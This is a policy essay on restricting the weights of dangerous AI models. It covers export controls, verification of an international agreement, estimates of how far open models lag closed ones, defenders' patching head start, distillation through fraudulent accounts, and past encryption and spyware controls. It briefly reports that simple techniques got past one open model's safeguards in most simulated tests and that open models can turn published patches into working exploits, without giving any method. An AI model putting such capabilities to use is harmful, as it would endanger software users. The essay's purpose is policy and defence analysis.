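The EU has a common dual-use regulation. Its control list draws largely on Wassenaar and similar regimes. Sending controlled technology out of the EU electronically counts as an export, but technology in the public domain is exempt. National authorities can also require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item may be used in a weapons programme, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. This power resembles the American is-informed letter.

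An EU country can add its own export controls for reasons of public security, and other members can then apply them to their own exporters. If the French developer Mistral built a dangerous closed model, France could restrict the export of its weights without waiting for the rest of the EU. But sending the weights from Paris to Berlin would normally need no licence, so the control would not stop copies from spreading within the EU.

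### What an agreement on weights would have to verify

If the United States and China agreed not to publish the weights of models with certain dangerous abilities, each would need to know whether the other's models had those abilities. Published models are easy to test, but closed ones are harder because neither government would give its best weights to the other's inspectors.

The owner could instead let inspectors send prompts to the model, with its safeguards off, while it ran on the owner's servers. The inspectors would need to confirm that the owner had not substituted a weaker model. The owner could give them a hash of the weights file beforehand, which would identify the file without revealing the weights. The inspectors would still need a trusted way to confirm that the server was running that file. They would also learn a good deal about the model from its answers.

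Open publication would be easy to detect, but only after the weights had spread. Detection could still deter a breach, because the other country could respond by publishing its own models. In the example with harm of 3, a country that breaks the agreement gains 1 once, but both countries then publish and lose 3 in every later round. A government that expected to leave office soon, or thought its lead would soon end, might take the immediate gain anyway.

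A government could also leak weights through an anonymous account and blame a thief. To trace the leak by comparing weights, investigators would need the original file, which the suspected country would probably refuse to provide.

Private transfers would be much harder to detect. If China gave a closed model to a friendly country's armed forces, the copy might never appear in public. Registers and access logs would not show a copy at a secret site, so each government would have to rely mostly on its intelligence services and informants. A promise not to publish weights is therefore a more realistic starting point than a promise to share them with nobody.

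Each country would also want evidence that the other protected its weights from theft. Independent auditors could check security without opening the model files. But each side's developers have to keep out the other's spies, among other attackers, so neither side would want to show the other its defences in detail. To avoid this, auditors from a third country could report only whether a site met an agreed standard.

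Finally, each country would have to bind its companies and their subsidiaries wherever they operated. If the agreement covered only releases from American and Chinese territory, a developer could send its weights to a subsidiary in Singapore and publish them there. Both countries would also need to bring into the agreement any other country whose developers caught up.

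## What restrictions achieve, and at what cost

An agency can easily count the weight transfers it has refused, but that number is a poor measure of safety. If BIS refused a closed model to 500 foreign companies and all of them downloaded an equally good open one the next day, the refusals would have averted almost no harm. If a terrorist group never applied because it expected a refusal, the restriction might have averted a great deal without refusing anyone. It is better to estimate the harm averted:

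harm averted = months of delay × harm expected per month × share of dangerous actors with no substitute

Suppose that dangerous actors would cause $100 million of harm a month with a certain model, that a restriction keeps it from them for three months, and that a fifth of them have no equally good alternative. The restriction would then avert 3 × $100 million × 0.2 = $60 million of harm.

### Why the three terms are hard to measure

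The delay a restriction adds is the time between when a dangerous actor would otherwise have obtained the weights and when it obtains them or an equally capable model. Nobody can observe the first date. Because the actor can use an open model once one is equally capable, the capability lag between closed and open models is roughly the longest delay that a control on closed weights can add. The actual delay may be much shorter, and forbidding a company to publish weights it never meant to publish adds none.

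The expected harm per month depends on rare events. Analysts can compare fraud losses before and after a model's release, although many other things change in the same months. They have no such record for an engineered pathogen. The harm also varies over time, because attackers take time to learn what a model can do and defenders gradually fix the weaknesses it exposes.

In calculating the share of actors with no substitute, each actor should count in proportion to the harm it could do. Suppose one intelligence service accounts for $80 million of $100 million in potential harm and can steal the weights, while ten small groups account for the other $20 million and have no substitute. The share is then only a fifth, even though ten of the eleven actors have no substitute.

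A substitute can also be good enough even if it is worse than the restricted model. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's open V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. But V4-Pro did not get as far into the simulated network, and repeated attempts help only if the model can sometimes get past the step where it usually fails.

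### How far open models trail

Raschka measured how far open models lag behind closed ones overall, using an index that puts models from different periods on one scale. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. On 3 December 2026 the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and Amazon's Ergo scored 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier.

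The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days at release to 93 within a month. For earlier open models, the lag at release ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A thief who took an unreleased model could therefore gain a lead longer than these lags.

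Barry's estimate of six to seven months covers only cyber skills. It is based on an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can construct exploits. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points means little.

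The two estimates differ mainly because they measure different abilities, and the lag varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, includes a seven-month lag in working out furniture assembly from photographs. The estimates also have different dates, and Barry's came out before Kimi K3.1 Pro.

AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated corporate network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI is less confident in the network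 result because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders.

Estimates of how far open models lag closed ones vary with the test used. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) bases its estimate on overall scores, averaged from January 2026 onwards. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on benchmarks with secret questions. Developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, so secret ones may be a better guide to how models perform on new tasks.

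| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall score on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Overall score, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber benchmarks, mostly exploits | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with secret questions | 8–10 months |

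Officials should plan around the lag estimated for the specific danger they want to prevent. Based on these figures, officials working on cyber threats would plan for four to seven months. None of the estimates covers biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

Projecting the lag forward is risky. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended a shrinking trend on one index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. He doubted the result because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's index showed a lag of 93 days.

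### Whether defenders can use the delay

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), Uren argued that open models had made it pointless to debate who should have Anthropic's strongest cyber model. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren was right that cyber capabilities would spread, but CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for cyber work when it came out, was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Defenders still had some months to make useful preparations.

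Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best evidence that a head start can help. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that selected defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to everyone, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its limited release worked. Finding a vulnerability also doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the fix.

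Suppose a new closed model can find 1,200 serious flaws in common software, and defenders who have the model fix 300 a month, so patching takes four months. A flaw-month of exposure is one flaw that attackers with an equally capable model could exploit for one month.

- **Weights published at once:** attackers have the model for all four months, while an average of 600 flaws remain. Exposure is 4 × 600 = 2,400 flaw-months.
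- **Open equal after three months:** attackers have it for the last month, while an average of 150 flaws remain. Exposure is 150.
- **Open equal after six months:** defenders finished two months earlier. Exposure is zero.

The three-month lag ends a month before patching is complete, but it still removes 94 per cent of the exposure because most of the flaws have been patched by the time attackers have the model. In general, if patching takes *T* months at a steady rate and the lag is *L* months, with *L* less than *T*, the fraction of exposure left is (1 − *L*/*T*)².

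The result depends heavily on when defenders get the model:

| When defenders start | Exposure with a three-month lag | Exposure with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 150 | 0 |
| After two months | 1,350 | 0 |
| When the open model appears | 2,400 | 2,400 |

If defenders have no access to the closed model, the delay only postpones the same exposure. In this example, a restriction loses most of its benefit if it shuts out hospitals and software volunteers along with attackers.

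The steady rate is optimistic. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 and press reports that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. Lambert took the strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people had joined the effort. But if defenders were overwhelmed and fixed the same 1,200 flaws at only 150 a month, patching would take eight months, and a three-month lag would remove only 61 per cent of the exposure.

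Patching can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was and users remain exposed until they receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the update reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. The patching time in the calculation should therefore run until users have installed the fix, and a short gap between publishing a fix and delivering it helps almost as much as a longer lag.

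Some defences take much longer than four months. If a vaccine takes two years to develop and distribute, a three-month delay covers an eighth of that time, and a restriction has to last through many generations of models to cover the rest.

### Distillation as a route without weights

A rival can distil a hosted model without having its weights. American developers have accused several Chinese companies of covertly distilling their models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three laboratories of using fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to a policy memo from Fudan University in Shanghai. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks.

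In July, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable as a source for Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had an internal platform that let it switch between methods of access to avoid detection. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this, and Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation. In a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a spokesperson said that the Americans had no evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. The spokesperson also called the accusation a double standard, saying, without giving evidence, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

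The short interval counts in Moonshot's favour but does not clear the company. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and again from 1 July, about 18 days in total before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. At the daily rate Anthropic alleged against Alibaba, Moonshot could have collected about 12 million exchanges in that time, but it would then have had to train on them very quickly. It could also have used older American models over a longer period, and Kratsios accused it of distilling "U.S. models" as well as Fable.

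The number of exchanges does not measure how much capability the rival gained. At 2,000 tokens each, the 28.8 million interactions would total about 58 billion tokens. A model with a trillion weights would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ training operations, so the copied answers would make up about a third of one per cent of its training data. The rival would still have to do nearly all of the basic training itself. But a small amount of excellent material can matter much more in the later stages, when a model learns to reason through problems and write code.

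Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that distillation is not the main reason Chinese laboratories keep up. The GLM-5.3 model has only about 750 billion parameters, yet it beat Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some benchmarks, and a model that imitated those two would not normally surpass them. The developer could have combined distillation with good methods of its own, so the result limits how much distillation can explain but does not rule out that it helped.

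Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that administration officials treat small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development, but call it theft when a company does it on an industrial scale through fraudulent accounts or evasive access.

Distillation matters mainly because it can shorten the delay that a restriction on weights creates. A small criminal group lacks the chips and staff to train a strong model on answers copied from a restricted one. But if a large developer does so and publishes the resulting model, the group gets a substitute for free.

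Limits on chips and on bulk querying may therefore cause more delay than limits on the weights. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the government and American developers tightened limits on both in November 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

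If Moonshot were the only open developer and each major release came out two months behind the closed frontier, its best model would trail the frontier by an average of five months if it released every six months (2 + 6/2), or eight months if it released every twelve (2 + 12/2). Other developers' releases would shorten this lag unless the same limits slowed them too.

### Encryption controls in the 1990s

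Governments have tried to restrict software before. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could easily export mass-market products only if they used short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all. Netscape made a strong version of its browser for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by the weak version in eight days, using computers at his institute.

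US export controls did little to stop anyone determined to have strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP appeared in 1991 and soon spread abroad. By 1999 a team at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong algorithms. The US government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

The export controls probably delayed ordinary people abroad from using strong encryption, since they used whatever encryption came with their browser. That helped intelligence agencies that wanted to read a lot of ordinary traffic. But terrorists and spies who knew the risk could download PGP. In the formula's terms, the delay lasted years for most users, but few of the dangerous ones lacked a substitute.

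American companies lost sales and had to maintain two versions of their products. In 2015, fifteen years after the government dropped the requirement for weak keys, many browsers and websites still supported export-grade encryption, and researchers showed that attackers could make them use it. Americans were vulnerable as well.

Encryption software is only partly comparable to model weights. A good programmer can write an encryption program from a published description, so foreign suppliers appeared quickly. Few organisations can train a frontier model, so a restriction on weights can work for longer, provided every capable developer keeps its model closed. Once one of them publishes an equally capable model, the situation is much the same as it was with PGP.

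### Controls on intrusion software

Controls on hacking tools are a closer comparison, because attackers and defenders use the same techniques. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control products that create, deliver or command "intrusion software", after reports that Western companies had sold spyware to repressive governments.

BIS proposed an American version in May 2015. Security researchers objected that the wording also covered much of their work, such as sending a foreign colleague code that demonstrates a flaw. That autumn HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. BIS abandoned its draft, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

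European governments gained some power over individual spyware companies. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But the spyware trade kept growing. Israel, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, licensed NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to many governments.

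These controls worked best when a known company was selling to a known customer, and the same would be true of a control on closed weights. They could not remove the knowledge behind the product or stop a supplier whose own government approved the sale. Officials who restrict the weights of a strong cyber model can avoid the main mistake of 2013 by writing the exemptions for defenders first. Commerce made a similar mistake in June 2026, when it restricted Mythos 5 and did not exempt approved organisations until two weeks later.

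### What lawful users pay

Lawful users bear the cost of a restriction from its first day, whether or not it prevents any harm. If the restriction in the first example cost them $25 million a month, they would bear $75 million in costs over three months to prevent $60 million of harm. The restriction would be worthwhile if it cost less than $20 million a month.

The June directive to Anthropic did badly on this measure. It cut off allied users and some people who defend computer systems, but if Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could find the same flaws with other models.

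Customers may also move to Chinese models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports a surge in the use of open-weight models, which the head of the software company Kong attributed to the price of flagship models. Mozilla's chief technology officer said cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less and are good enough for many routine tasks. Price was already driving the change, and a sudden shutdown gives customers another reason to want a model that nobody can switch off, but the two motives are hard to separate. According to the Chinese ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups urged the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

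Displacement also weakens security, because a user who moves from a hosted service to a downloaded model escapes monitoring. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that strict limits without supervised alternatives will move demand into informal channels and to providers outside Western rules. It cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is good evidence that people evade workplace bans on convenient products, but weaker evidence about restrictions on a closed model's weights, which an employee cannot get just by ignoring a rule.

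Researchers outside the large companies lose access to restricted weights, and hosted access cannot fully replace it. AISI points out that some safety research requires the weights, including part of its own work on what happens inside models. Officials could reduce this loss by approving a few secure research sites, but that would create more copies to protect.

Poorer countries would suffer much of the harm from a broad rule. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and 30 of those had the processors that AI needs. Organisations elsewhere can download a small open model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs without sending their data abroad. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone.

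Restricting only models that show dangerous abilities in tests would avoid most of this harm. A model that fits on a phone is far below the frontier, and few organisations in those countries could run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A broad ban on open weights would cover the cassava model, but this narrower rule would not. Some harm would remain, because developers often use large open models to make small ones.

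### The case for a partial delay

Supporters of restrictions can accept that every dangerous ability will eventually spread and still defend a delay of a few months. Their case depends on the possible harm being severe and on defences improving in the meantime.

Suppose that, once a model is public, there is a 0.2 per cent chance in the first month that someone uses it in an attack that kills a million people. The chance then falls by 10 per cent each month as vaccines, monitoring and the screening of laboratory orders improve. These numbers are invented, but they show how the argument works:

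- expected attacks if the model is public now: 0.002 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.02
- expected attacks if it becomes public in three months: 0.02 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.0146
- expected deaths averted: (0.02 − 0.0146) × 1,000,000 ≈ 5,400

A three-month delay removes 27 per cent of the total risk, and a six-month delay would remove 47 per cent. If defences never improved, the monthly risk would stay at 0.2 per cent, and a three-month delay would remove only 2.5 per cent of the risk over ten years.

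Even a short delay can help defenders, because the benefit can recur with every generation of models. If dangerous actors always work with models a few months older than the defenders' own, defenders can keep finding weaknesses first. This works only if defenders have access to each new model and act on what they find.

A restriction can still be worthwhile if a few states steal the weights. Suppose that 1,000 groups have access to a public model, and that each independently has a 0.01 per cent chance of misusing it in a given month. The chance that at least one does so that month is about 9.5 per cent. If only five parties have the model, each with the same chance of misusing it, the figure is about 0.05 per cent. A state may be more capable than the average group, but it has more to lose from releasing a pathogen that could reach its own people.

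This reasoning is sound, but it does not justify every restriction. If only a fifth of the risk comes from actors who have no substitute for the restricted model, the three-month delay averts about 1,080 expected deaths instead of 5,400. Even at $1 million a life, far less than rich countries normally use, the benefit is about $1.1 billion, compared with the $75 million cost in the earlier example. If an attack were a hundred times less likely, the benefit would be about $11 million, which is less than the restriction would cost.
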